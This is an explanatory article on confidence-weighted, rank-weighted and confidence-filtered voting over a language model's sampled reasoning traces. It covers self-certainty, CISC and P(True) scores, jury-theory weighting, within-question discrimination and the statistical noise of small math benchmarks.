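# Confidence-weighted and confidence-filtered voting over reasoning traces

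## Majority voting and what weights can change

Confidence-weighted and confidence-filtered voting combine the final answers from a language model's many attempts at the same question. Plain majority voting returns the most common answer. The confidence-based methods first score each attempt by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured particular words as it wrote. They then either give high-scoring attempts a larger vote or discard low-scoring attempts before the count. Researchers have tested them mainly on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where short final answers make voting and marking easy.

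### Sampling and counting

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one text per question. Sampling draws the next token at random, with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's raw score and T is a setting called the temperature. The higher the temperature, the more the draws spread beyond the top few tokens. A *trace* is one complete sampled attempt, including both the reasoning text and the final answer. An early random choice affects everything after it, so two traces of the same question can reason differently and reach different answers.

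Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over traces in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, so the literature also calls it self-consistency. They sampled 40 traces per question, extracted the final answers and returned the most frequent one. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, they used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled each token from the 40 most likely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

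Majority voting is still in use, though the models in that paper are long obsolete. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) describes it as very common and gives its simplicity as the main attraction, since in principle it works with any reasoning model and needs no further training. Its drawback is the number of tokens it uses. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that raising the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on a 30-question mathematics exam took 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens. If some of those traces are visibly worse than others, counting them all equally looks wasteful.

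Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting each vote in 2022, using the probability the model assigned to the whole trace, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The adjusted probabilities were so similar that all votes had nearly equal weight. Without the length adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%, presumably because a trace's raw probability shrinks with each added token, which lets the shortest traces dominate the vote.

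Most later schemes start from *token confidence*, a number that is higher when the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on few tokens. Averaging it over all or part of a trace gives one *trace confidence*. The voting rule itself is simple. Write w(t) for the weight of trace t. Each answer a receives the total

V(a) = sum of w(t) over all traces t that end in a,

and the answer with the largest total wins. Majority voting sets every weight to 1. *Confidence-weighted voting* uses the trace confidence, or some function of it. *Rank-weighted voting*, or Borda voting, uses the trace's position in the confidence ranking, so that the lowest-scoring trace gets 1, the next 2 and so on. *Confidence filtering* keeps only the highest-scoring share of traces, such as the top 10%, which amounts to giving all the others a weight of 0.

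### Why a vote can succeed when most traces fail

The term "majority" is used loosely here, since the winning answer only needs more traces than any single rival, which can be far fewer than half. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give the extreme case, in which an answer that appears in only 20% of traces wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. In the worst case for the vote, every wrong trace gives the same wrong answer, and the right answer needs more than half of the traces to win.

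Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much scattering contributes, using 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, at each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The right answer was the most common one on 45% of problems but held an outright majority on only 20%. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems on which most traces were wrong. At least one attempt was right on 88% of problems. Reweighting can improve on the plain count only on the 43% of problems where the right answer is among the traces but a wrong answer outnumbers it.

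Adding traces does not close that gap. The vote converges to whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) puts a bound on the speed. Let γ be the difference in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up, and A the number of possible answers. A vote of K independent traces then returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

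1 − (A − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2).

Bay and Yearick saw a median of about 13 distinct answers per problem. With 13 possible answers, 122 traces guarantee 95% reliability when the most common answer leads by 30 percentage points, and a lead of 10 points requires 1,097 traces for the same guarantee. The bound is conservative, and in the MATH-500 data the vote had levelled off by about 64 traces. When the most common answer is wrong, adding traces reduces the chance that the vote returns the right answer by luck, until it almost never does.

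### How much weight it takes to overturn a vote

Suppose n traces end in the right answer and their weights average u, while m traces end in some wrong answer and their weights average v. The totals are n × u and m × v. With positive weights, the right answer beats the wrong one exactly when

u / v > m / n.

Suppose n traces give the right answer and m give a particular wrong answer. The right answer gets the larger weighted total if its traces' average weight is more than m/n times that of the wrong answer's traces. This must hold for every wrong answer, though usually only the most popular one matters. If the right answer already leads, m/n is below 1 and equal weights are enough. If it trails by three to one, its traces must carry on average more than three times the weight of the wrong answer's traces.

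Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, describe a question on which four of five traces give the same wrong answer, each with a score of 1, and the fifth is right with a score of 2. The score ranks the traces perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. If one of the wrong traces had scored 2 and the right one had scored 1, the wrong answer would have won by 5 to 1. Voting accuracy on such a question therefore does not measure the quality of the score, and a good score does not guarantee a better vote.

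The condition concerns a ratio of averages, so the scale of the score matters as well as its ordering. If right traces average 17.5 on some confidence measure and wrong ones 17.0, the ratio is 1.03, and raw weights can only break near-ties. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem. Replacing scores with ranks or raising them to a power spreads them out. Filtering goes further by giving each trace that survives the cut a weight of 1 and every other trace a weight of 0. The average weight of a group is then the fraction of it that survives, and u/v is the ratio of the two survival rates. This ratio has no upper limit, but it can also fall to zero if the cut removes every right trace.

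Taubenfeld and colleagues calculated the effect of a weight ratio of 2 when there are two possible answers. Giving right traces twice the weight of wrong ones lowers the share that the right answer needs from one half to one third. A model that is right 60% of the time then needs fewer than 10 traces to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 40 under a plain vote. These figures assume a hypothetical oracle that knows which traces are right, so they show what a very good score could achieve but are little evidence of what token confidence achieves.

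### The weights that jury theory recommends

Political scientists and economists studied weighted votes long before language models existed. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters choose between two options and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, dealt with voters of unequal ability. The best rule gives a voter who is right with probability p a weight proportional to the log-odds,

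w = log( p / (1 − p) ).

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) illustrates the gain from weighting votes with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Following one of the best voters gives 90.0% accuracy, a simple majority gives 87.7%, and log-odds weights give 92.7%. These weights are about 2.20 for the strong voters and 0.41 for the weak, so the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree. Each voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy. A voter at 50% gets a weight of zero, and a voter below 50% gets a negative weight, so the vote counts against the option it names.

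The result assumes two options that are equally likely beforehand, independent voters, and known accuracies. Sampled traces fit these assumptions badly. Mathematics questions can have any number of possible answers, and independence fails once problems of differing difficulty are pooled. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation (0.0007) between repeated sessions on a fixed problem, but when they pooled all problems, the correctness of two attempts at the same problem correlated at 0.40 because both faced the same difficulty. Learning that one trace is wrong is therefore strong evidence that other traces on that problem are wrong too. Dependence can even make a unanimous vote always wrong, as in one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, where exactly one of three voters is sure to be wrong but nobody knows which.

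The hardest requirement to meet is that the voters' accuracies be known. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, found that when accuracies must be estimated from each voter's past record, no rule is best for all possible accuracies. For short records, they use a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which cannot take advantage of a single outstanding voter the way the log-odds rule can. A trace has no past record, so its confidence score must be used instead, but an average of token confidences is not a probability of being right. On a question the model usually gets wrong, the log-odds rule would assign negative weights, which a scheme with only positive weights cannot do. Jury theory supports giving better voters more weight, but it offers little reason to think that a raw confidence score is the right weight.

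### Telling traces apart, and telling questions apart

The usual measure of how well a score separates correct traces from wrong ones is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 wrong traces tend to score higher than correct ones.

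The AUROC can depend heavily on which pairs of traces are compared. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten traces of each. On the easy question, nine traces are correct and one is wrong, and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one is correct and nine are wrong, and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty traces gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong trace. In 81 of them, the correct trace comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, so the correct trace scores higher. Another 18 pairs come from the same question and tie. Each tie counts as half, so together they add 9. In the last pair, the wrong trace scores higher. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either question, however, every trace has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

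Only differences in score between traces of the same question can affect a vote. Multiplying all the weights on one question by ten doesn't change which answer wins, so a score that is equally high for every trace of an easy question and equally low for every trace of a hard one has no effect on the results. *Within-question discrimination* is the AUROC among traces of the same question, averaged over the questions that have both right and wrong traces. *Cross-question discrimination* is how often, given two questions that the model gets right at different rates, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. It can help in deciding which questions deserve more traces or which answers to trust, but not in choosing between answers to the same question.

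A pooled AUROC mostly reflects differences between questions. Zhou and colleagues found that about 99% of the pairs in their data compared traces from different questions, so a confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it is almost useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues had made the same criticism of calibration, which measures whether stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 0.95 to every answer on questions it gets right 95% of the time and 0.05 to every answer on questions it gets right 5% of the time. But all its answers to a given question then have the same weight, so a weighted vote gives the same result as a majority vote.

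### What a weak signal can do

To estimate how much a realistic confidence score could change the vote, we can use a within-question AUROC of 0.615, the average that Zhou and colleagues measured for two token-confidence scores. Suppose half of a large set of traces end in the right answer and half in the same wrong answer, so the plain vote is a tie. Suppose also that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The two average scores are then about 0.41 standard deviations apart, and the distributions overlap heavily.

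Under rank weights, a right trace sits on average 55.75% of the way up the ranking and a wrong trace 44.25%, a ratio of 1.26 to 1. A filter that keeps the top 10% of all traces retains about 13.5% of the right ones and 6.5% of the wrong ones, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. For uneven splits, the same calculation shows that rank weights can overturn a wrong answer's lead of up to about 56 to 44, and the filter a lead of up to about 67 to 33. The same weak score affects the vote much more when it is used to discard traces than when it is used to weight them, because the score distributions of right and wrong traces differ most, in proportion, at their upper ends.

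Weighting and filtering affect the vote just as strongly when the confidence signal is misleading. If wrong traces tend to score higher, so that the AUROC is 0.385, every ratio above is inverted. A right answer with 60% of the traces still wins under rank weights but loses under the filter. An average AUROC of 0.615 over many questions very probably includes some questions with values below 0.5, and on those a strict filter can lose a vote that simple majority voting would have won. The calculation also assumes many traces. A top-10% filter leaves 51 of 512 traces, which is a reasonable number for a vote, but only 2 of 20.

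### The benchmarks, and how much their scores can show

Most of the evidence comes from a few small test sets. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and BRUMO is Brown University's olympiad. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses the standard set in this literature, which is 30 problems each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT February 2025 and BRUMO 2025. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, so wrong traces can split among only three answers, fewer than on an open-ended problem.

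The table gives the sizes together with results that Fu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-8B, a small open reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | One trace (%) | Majority of 512 traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 points | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 points | 76.9 | 82.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 3.3 points | 58.1 | 69.6 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30 | 3.3 points | 80.0 | 93.2 |
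| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Scores on a thirty-question test such as AIME are noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need*, a 2025 paper on how test design inflates reasoning results, reports repeated runs of one model on the same tests. Over the first 24 runs listed, accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 80.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.3% to 70.0% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, all but one of those runs fell between 62.1% and 69.7%.

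Researchers on confidence voting generally deal with this by resampling. Fu and colleagues generated a pool of 4,096 traces for every problem, drew a fresh working set of, say, 512 from the pool, applied each voting rule, and averaged over 64 such runs. This is a sound way to remove the luck of which traces happened to turn up, and it lets every rule vote on the same traces. But all 64 runs use the same 30 questions. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation that add up to the total:

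total variance = prediction variance + data variance.

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over more runs reduces it. Data variance comes from the test using one set of questions out of many equally suitable ones. Sampling more answers to the same questions does not reduce data variance or reveal it.

*Believe Your Model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 86.67 ± 0.00 for majority voting by a DeepSeek model on AIME 2024. The error bar is zero because the vote got 26 of the 30 questions right on every run. For a new set of 30 similar questions, the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), is 6.2 points, or nearly two questions either way.

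Comparing two voting rules on the same questions is easier than measuring either alone, and Wang recommends such paired comparisons for that reason. The rules agree on most questions, and only the disagreements help show which is better. Even so, a small gain can easily be due to chance. Suppose a weighted vote gets two more questions right than the plain vote on a 30-question AIME contest and loses none, a gain of 6.7 points. If the two rules were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and one or the other would win both questions half the time. To get below the usual 5% significance level, a rule that loses no questions has to win at least six. That is a gain of 20 points on AIME and 3 points on GPQA-Diamond.

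## Self-certainty and rank-weighted voting

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) changed two parts of the probability-weighted vote that had failed to beat a plain count in 2022. They score each trace using the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the tokens it sampled, and they weight each trace's vote by its rank instead of its raw score. The paper was posted in February 2025 and published at NeurIPS later that year.

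### The self-certainty score

Let p(j) be the model's probability for token j, and V the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The most uncertain distribution possible is the uniform one, in which every token has probability 1/V. Kang and colleagues measure how far the model's distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

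c = −(1/V) · sum of log(V · p(j)) over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

The value is 0 for a uniform distribution and grows as the probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens. The *self-certainty* of a trace is the average of c over all its tokens. It takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces these probabilities anyway.

An example with a four-token vocabulary can show how self-certainty differs from two older measures, entropy (which is higher when the model is less certain) and the log-probability of the sampled token.

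| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy | Log-probability of the drawn token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.16 or −3.00 |
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 | −0.69, −0.73 or −4.61 |

Entropy indicates more certainty when one token has 85% of the probability than when two tokens split almost all of it, while self-certainty indicates the opposite. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so in the two-way split, the two tokens at 1% count as much as the two leaders. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them very unlikely at any given step, and self-certainty mostly measures how unlikely they are. The sampled token's log-probability also depends on the random draw. With the 85% distribution,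 it is −0.16 if the leading token is drawn and −3.00 if one of the minor tokens is drawn.

Kang and colleagues also justify their choice theoretically by proving that a small training step that makes a target token more probable also raises self-certainty, provided the token's probability already exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Training on good text should therefore make the model more certain when it writes such text. But the proof applies to any target token, so training on a mistake would have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues describe how later researchers computed the score from only the k most probable tokens and used it as a reward in training.

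### From scores to ranks

Kang and colleagues illustrate the voting problem with a question from GSM8K. A glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. The right answer is $64. Of six traces, the most certain one gives 12.50, with a self-certainty score of 17.13. The next two give 64, with scores of 16.94 and 16.36, and the last three give 50, with scores of 16.21, 16.13 and 15.87.

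Adding up the scores gives 17.13 for 12.50, 33.30 for 64 and 48.21 for 50, so the most common answer, 50, wins, as in a plain vote. The highest and lowest trace scores differ by only 8%, far too little to overturn a lead of three traces to two. Averaging the scores for each answer instead makes 12.50 the winner, though only one trace gave it, and neither 50 nor 12.50 is correct.

Ranks spread the weights out. Among N traces, the one with rank r (1 for the most certain) gets the weight

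v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p.

The exponent p sets how much the ranking matters. At p = 0 every trace has a weight of 1, which is majority voting. At p = 1 the six traces have weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, as in the Borda count, an old method of combining ranked ballots. As p grows further, the most certain trace eventually outweighs all the others together. The totals for the glasses question are:

| p | 12.50 | 64 (correct) | 50 | Winner |
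|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| 2 | 36 | 41 | 14 | 64 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | 12.50 |

The right answer wins only when p is between about 0.5 and 2.5. Ranking also discards how far apart the scores are. At p = 1, the top-ranked of six traces gets six times the weight of the bottom one, even if their scores are almost identical and the order is noise.

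### Picking the most certain trace

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, at a temperature of 0.6. Kang and colleagues drew up to 64 traces per question and averaged the results over five repetitions. They used GSM8K and MATH, the latter a large set of competition problems. They also used LiveBench-Math, which came out after the model and so was less likely to be in its training data, and CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict the output of short Python programs. The table gives accuracy in percent for the larger samples.

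| Method | LiveBench-Math (32 traces) | GSM8K (64) | MATH (64) | CRUXEval-O (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace with a readable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Most certain trace | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority voting | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Borda voting, p = 0.3 | 26.47 | 91.07 | 63.60 | 50.42 |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

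Picking the most certain trace beats taking a single trace by 3 to 8 points, so the score carries information about correctness. But it scores 2 to 7 points lower than majority voting on every benchmark, so the number of traces that agree on an answer is better evidence than the certainty of any one of them.

Self-certainty was better at selecting correct traces than *perplexity*, a common measure that ranks traces by the average log-probability of their sampled tokens. On LiveBench-Math, increasing the number of traces from 8 to 32 raised the accuracy of the most certain trace from 20.87% to 22.01%, but lowered that of the trace with the best perplexity from 20.44% to 18.32%. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity favoured traces that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. The other measures they tried also tended to favour longer traces, while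 self-certainty hardly varied with length.

They also plotted the scores of right and wrong traces for one difficulty level of MATH, and the right ones scored higher on average. However, that plot pools traces from many questions, and in their data average self-certainty fell as problems got harder, for both right and wrong traces. When Zhou and colleagues retested a top-k version on reasoning models in 2026, it separated questions better than it separated traces of the same question.

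Picking a single trace is more useful for tasks like writing code, where voting is impossible because two correct programs are rarely identical. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing the most certain of 64 programs raised Llama's accuracy from 19.12% with greedy decoding to 21.90%. It raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model specialized in code, from 52.12% to 55.43%.

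In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) had already replaced the vote with token probabilities for a similar reason. Their agents took the candidate action whose tokens had the highest mean or minimum probability, depending on the task. With ten samples, this beat majority voting by 1.3 points on shell commands, 6.6 on shopping and 4.7 on household tasks, although the shopping test had only 50 queries.

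### What the ranks add to the vote

Borda voting improves on majority voting by much less. On MATH with 64 traces, p = 1.2 adds 0.7 points, or about 35 of the 5,000 test problems. On GSM8K, the best value of p adds 0.08 points, or about one question. A weak score should give gains of roughly this size, because rank weights can overturn only a narrow lead.

With few traces, much of the gain over majority voting probably comes from breaking ties. On MATH with 8 traces, adding up the raw scores gives 59.06%, compared with 59.08% for the best Borda vote and 58.60% for majority voting, even though raw scores can settle only ties and very close votes. With 64 traces, ties are rarer, and the raw sum improves on majority voting by just 0.11 points. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gives only 32.94% with 64 traces, presumably because some rare wrong answer nearly always has a high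 average.

Kang and colleagues tested several values of p on the same questions they used to report results. On MATH, the best value rose from 0.5 with 8 traces to 1.2 with 64. They advise tuning p on a few hundred questions with known answers where possible, and suggest 0.3 for up to 16 traces and 1.2 for 32 or more. The exact choice within this range made little difference in their main results, which cover four benchmarks at two sample sizes each. Averaged over those eight cases, the suggested values beat majority voting by 0.46 points, a fixed p of 1.2 by 0.36, and the best p for each case, chosen with hindsight, by 0.52.

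A larger exponent is riskier. With 8 traces, p = 2 did worse than majority voting on all four benchmarks. With 64 traces, it gave the best result on CRUXEval-O, 51.23%, but only 60.02% on MATH. The MATH figure may be a misprint, because it is well below the range of the graph of the same experiment.

Unequal weights have a cost, which may explain why larger samples can use a higher p. If the ranking were pure noise, a weighted vote would be about as reliable as a plain vote with

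(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

traces. For p = 2, that is 4.7 traces instead of 8, or 36 instead of 64. Losing three votes out of eight hurts accuracy more than going from 64 to 36, by which point extra traces add little.

The formula for certainty seems to matter less in voting than in picking a single trace. On the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, majority voting scored 37.99% and Borda voting with self-certainty scored 39.43%. Borda voting with the sum of squared probabilities, using its own best p, scored 39.35%, one problem fewer than with self-certainty.

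Kang and colleagues tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a single run on the 1,131 medium-difficulty problems in MATH. With 64 traces, majority voting scored 87.62% and Borda voting scored 88.06% at the best p. The difference is a net gain of five problems, which could easily be due to chance.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a separate model trained to grade the steps of a solution, did better than any of these votes on grade-school mathematics. It picked a correct trace on 95.15% of GSM8K questions, compared with 91.07% for the best Borda vote. On CRUXEval-O, which is outside its specialty, it scored 48.61%, below majority voting.

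### Fluent text or sound reasoning?

A language model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, so a fluent, familiar argument can score high even if one of its steps does not follow, and a correct but unusual step can score low. Some variation in scores is unrelated to reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found higher certainty on punctuation, mathematical symbols, digits and the later pieces of split words than on ordinary words, so a trace's average depends partly on its mix of tokens.

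Kang and colleagues argue that self-certainty responds to errors because a mistake lowers the model's certainty in the steps that follow. They illustrate this with only one example, in which one trace factors a quadratic equation wrongly and another solves it correctly with the quadratic formula. The wrong trace has an average self-certainty of 14.49 and the correct one 17.02, although the wrong trace has slightly better perplexity.

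Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested the idea more broadly by breaking the links between reasoning steps before scoring the traces. If the score depends on whether each step follows from the earlier ones, breaking those links should make it worse at picking correct traces. They used Qwen, Llama and Phi models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic, and selected the top trace by self-certainty, average log-probability or entropy.

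In one test, Kim and Kim hid earlier steps from the scoring model while it scored each new one, and accuracy did not fall substantially. In another, they shuffled the sentences of each trace. Averaged over the benchmarks and scores, accuracy fell from 48.66% to 48.40% for Qwen and from 29.05% to 29.01% for Llama, but rose from 31.88% to 32.96% for Phi. They conclude that these scores mainly reflect local fluency and familiar answer formats.

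The detailed results in their appendix make the case look weaker. The accuracies there do not match the main results and are much higher, averaging about 82% for Qwen before shuffling. Shuffling lowers these averages by 0.3 points for Qwen, 2.1 for Llama and 1.3 for Phi. For Llama with self-certainty, accuracy on MATH-500 falls from 52.2% to 46.2%. That six-point loss is large, because picking the most certain trace gained less than eight points on MATH in Kang and colleagues' experiments with a Llama model.

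Kim and Kim ran two more tests, using only Qwen on MATH-500. Paraphrasing every sentence changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or one question. Scoring only the beginning of each trace also made little difference to self-certainty's accuracy. But according to the appendix, Qwen's selected traces were already right on about 96% to 98% of these problems, so almost any choice would have done well. Many of the cuts also removed little text. The traces averaged 22,000 characters, so a typical one would fit within the first 10,000 tokens. The cut to 1,000 tokens is a harder test, and accuracy held up there too.

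Kim and Kim also proposed a remedy. They score each trace normally, score it again with the earlier steps hidden, and subtract half of the second score from the first. The resulting score should depend more on the chain of reasoning. The method raises average accuracy from 38.72% to 39.11% in the main results, but in the appendix it does slightly worse than plain self-certainty for all three models.

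## Asking the model to score its own answers

Self-certainty uses the probabilities a model produced while writing a trace. Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is right after the trace is finished. In February 2025, Taubenfeld and colleagues compared both kinds of score as vote weights in a method they call Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), and found that asking the model produced the best weights.

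### From scores to votes

CISC first gives each trace i a confidence score c(i). It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called the softmax:

w(i) = exp(c(i)/T) / sum of exp(c(j)/T) over all traces j.

Finally, it adds up the weights for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. T is a temperature separate from the one used in sampling. The ratio between two traces' weights, exp((c(i) − c(j))/T), depends only on T and the difference between their scores.

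Suppose three of six traces give answer A with a score of 0.70 each, two give B with 0.90 each, and one gives C with 0.95. The table shows each answer's share of the total weight.

| T | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 34% | 17% | A |
| 1 | 45% | 36% | 19% | A |
| 0.2 | 25% | 46% | 29% | B |
| 0.05 | 1% | 42% | 57% | C |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1% | 99% | C |

When T is high, the shares are almost the same as in a plain majority vote, and when T is very low, the highest-scoring trace alone determines the answer. B wins only when T is between about 0.07 and 0.49.

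The right T depends on the scale of the scores, so Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and type of score. They searched values from 0.0001 to 10,000 on a held-out 10% of the questions, pooled from all their datasets. CISC therefore needs some questions with known answers to work at its best.

A badly chosen T can do real damage. On a 0–100 scale with T = 1, a trace rated 95 gets 148 times the weight of one rated 90. With 30 traces per question, this made accuracy 2.6% lower than majority voting, whereas a tuned T made it 0.3% higher. (These percentages and the gains below are relative, so a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 2%.)

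### Four scores compared

The simplest score is the response probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the trace. This is the same length-adjusted weight that failed to improve the vote in 2022. For a stated rating, the model receives a short prompt after its finished trace and writes its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale of 0 to 100. The last score, P(True), uses the same prompt as the 0-or-1 rating but takes the probability the model assigns to the digit 1 instead of the digit it writes. Two traces that would both get a written 1 can therefore have different scores, such as 0.99 and 0.60.

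Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. None was trained for long reasoning, and a typical trace had hundreds of tokens. The roughly 17,000 questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks). The researchers generated 30 traces per question and repeatedly drew sets of 5 or 10 from them. The table gives averages over all models and datasets.

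| Score | Accuracy gain, 5 traces | Accuracy gain, 10 traces | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted ones | Calibration error | Within-question measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Rating, 0–100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

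Ten traces weighted by P(True) did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones, a reduction of 46%. This reduction is much larger than the accuracy gain because majority voting improves slowly after the first few traces, so matching even a small gain takes many extra votes. On MATH, P(True) with 10 traces raised accuracy by 2.0% and reduced the number of traces needed by 34%. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by only 0.6% but reduced the number of traces needed by 53%.

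Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only to settle tied votes, they gained 1.3% with 5 traces and 0.7% with 10, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for full CISC. As with self-certainty, taking the single highest-scoring trace did worse than majority voting, by 4.5% with 10 traces.

### Why the best-calibrated score was the worst weight

After rescaling, the 0-or-1 rating has the lowest calibration error in the table, but it is the least useful vote weight. This can happen because a rating can be well calibrated entirely by separating easy questions from hard ones, without separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

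Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore proposed measuring within-question discrimination. Their version pools the pairs of right and wrong traces from all questions instead of averaging over questions, so a question with 15 right and 15 wrong traces contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 right and 1 wrong contributes 29. The four scores rank in the same order on this measure as they do on savings in traces. With only four scores, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, but the arithmetic of voting predicts this result.

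P(True) scored above 50% for every model on every dataset, ranging from 53.5% to 81.4%. Larger models were not consistently better. The lowest score came from Qwen2.5-72B on BIG-Bench Hard, and the highest from the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K.

There is also some evidence that flawed reasoning is more common in traces the model scores lower. Two doctoral students looked for flawed reasoning in 90 MMLU-Pro traces without seeing the model's scores or the right answers. They found flaws in 67% of the traces with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. In 38% of the low-confidence traces, the model had worked out an answer that was not among the options, compared with 13% of the high-confidence ones. Calculations were left unfinished in 22% of the low-confidence traces and 2% of the high-confidence ones. A reader can spot both problems without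 being able to solve the question, so these results don't show that the model can detect subtler errors.

### Weaker results on reasoning models

P(True) is less reliable on models trained to reason at length. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems. Across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, within-question AUROC averaged 0.57 for P(True) and 0.53 for a 0–100 rating. The AUROC for P(True) ranged from 0.72 for Nemotron2-9B to 0.44 for Ministral3-14B, both on AIME 2025, and was below 0.5 for Ministral3-14B on all four benchmarks.

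Iwase and colleagues also measured how many generated tokens each voting method needs to reach a given accuracy. For Ministral, they set the target at three quarters of the improvement that majority voting eventually gives over a single trace. To reach that target, voting with P(True) needed 1.9 times as many tokens as majority voting on AIME 2025 and 2.3 times as many on BRUMO 2025.

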